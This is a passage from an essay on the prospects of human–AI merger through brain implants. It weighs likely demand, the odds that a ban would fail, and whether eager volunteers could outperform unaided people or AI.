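This assumes that people will want implants just as much in every future year. They might want them less as AI outside the head gets better. If the annual chance were 2% in the first decade and then halved every decade, the total chance of failure would never exceed about 33%. A long delay would also give superhuman AI more time to arrive first.

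A better reply is that a merger doesn't need majority support. If 11% of American adults would consider a brain chip, that is nearly 30 million people, and a company could begin with a few hundred. Some people would want one for its own sake. Arbaugh had strong practical reasons to get his implant, but according to Vance, he also loved the idea of becoming a cyborg. A ban would have to stop such people in every country, including any that hoped to profit from the surgery.

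This makes it quite likely that some healthy person will eventually have a permanent implant, but not that anyone will become superhuman by merging with a machine, because even eager volunteers can get only what engineers know how to build. Everyone else would be under pressure to follow only if the volunteers clearly outperformed both people using AI without implants and AI working alone.
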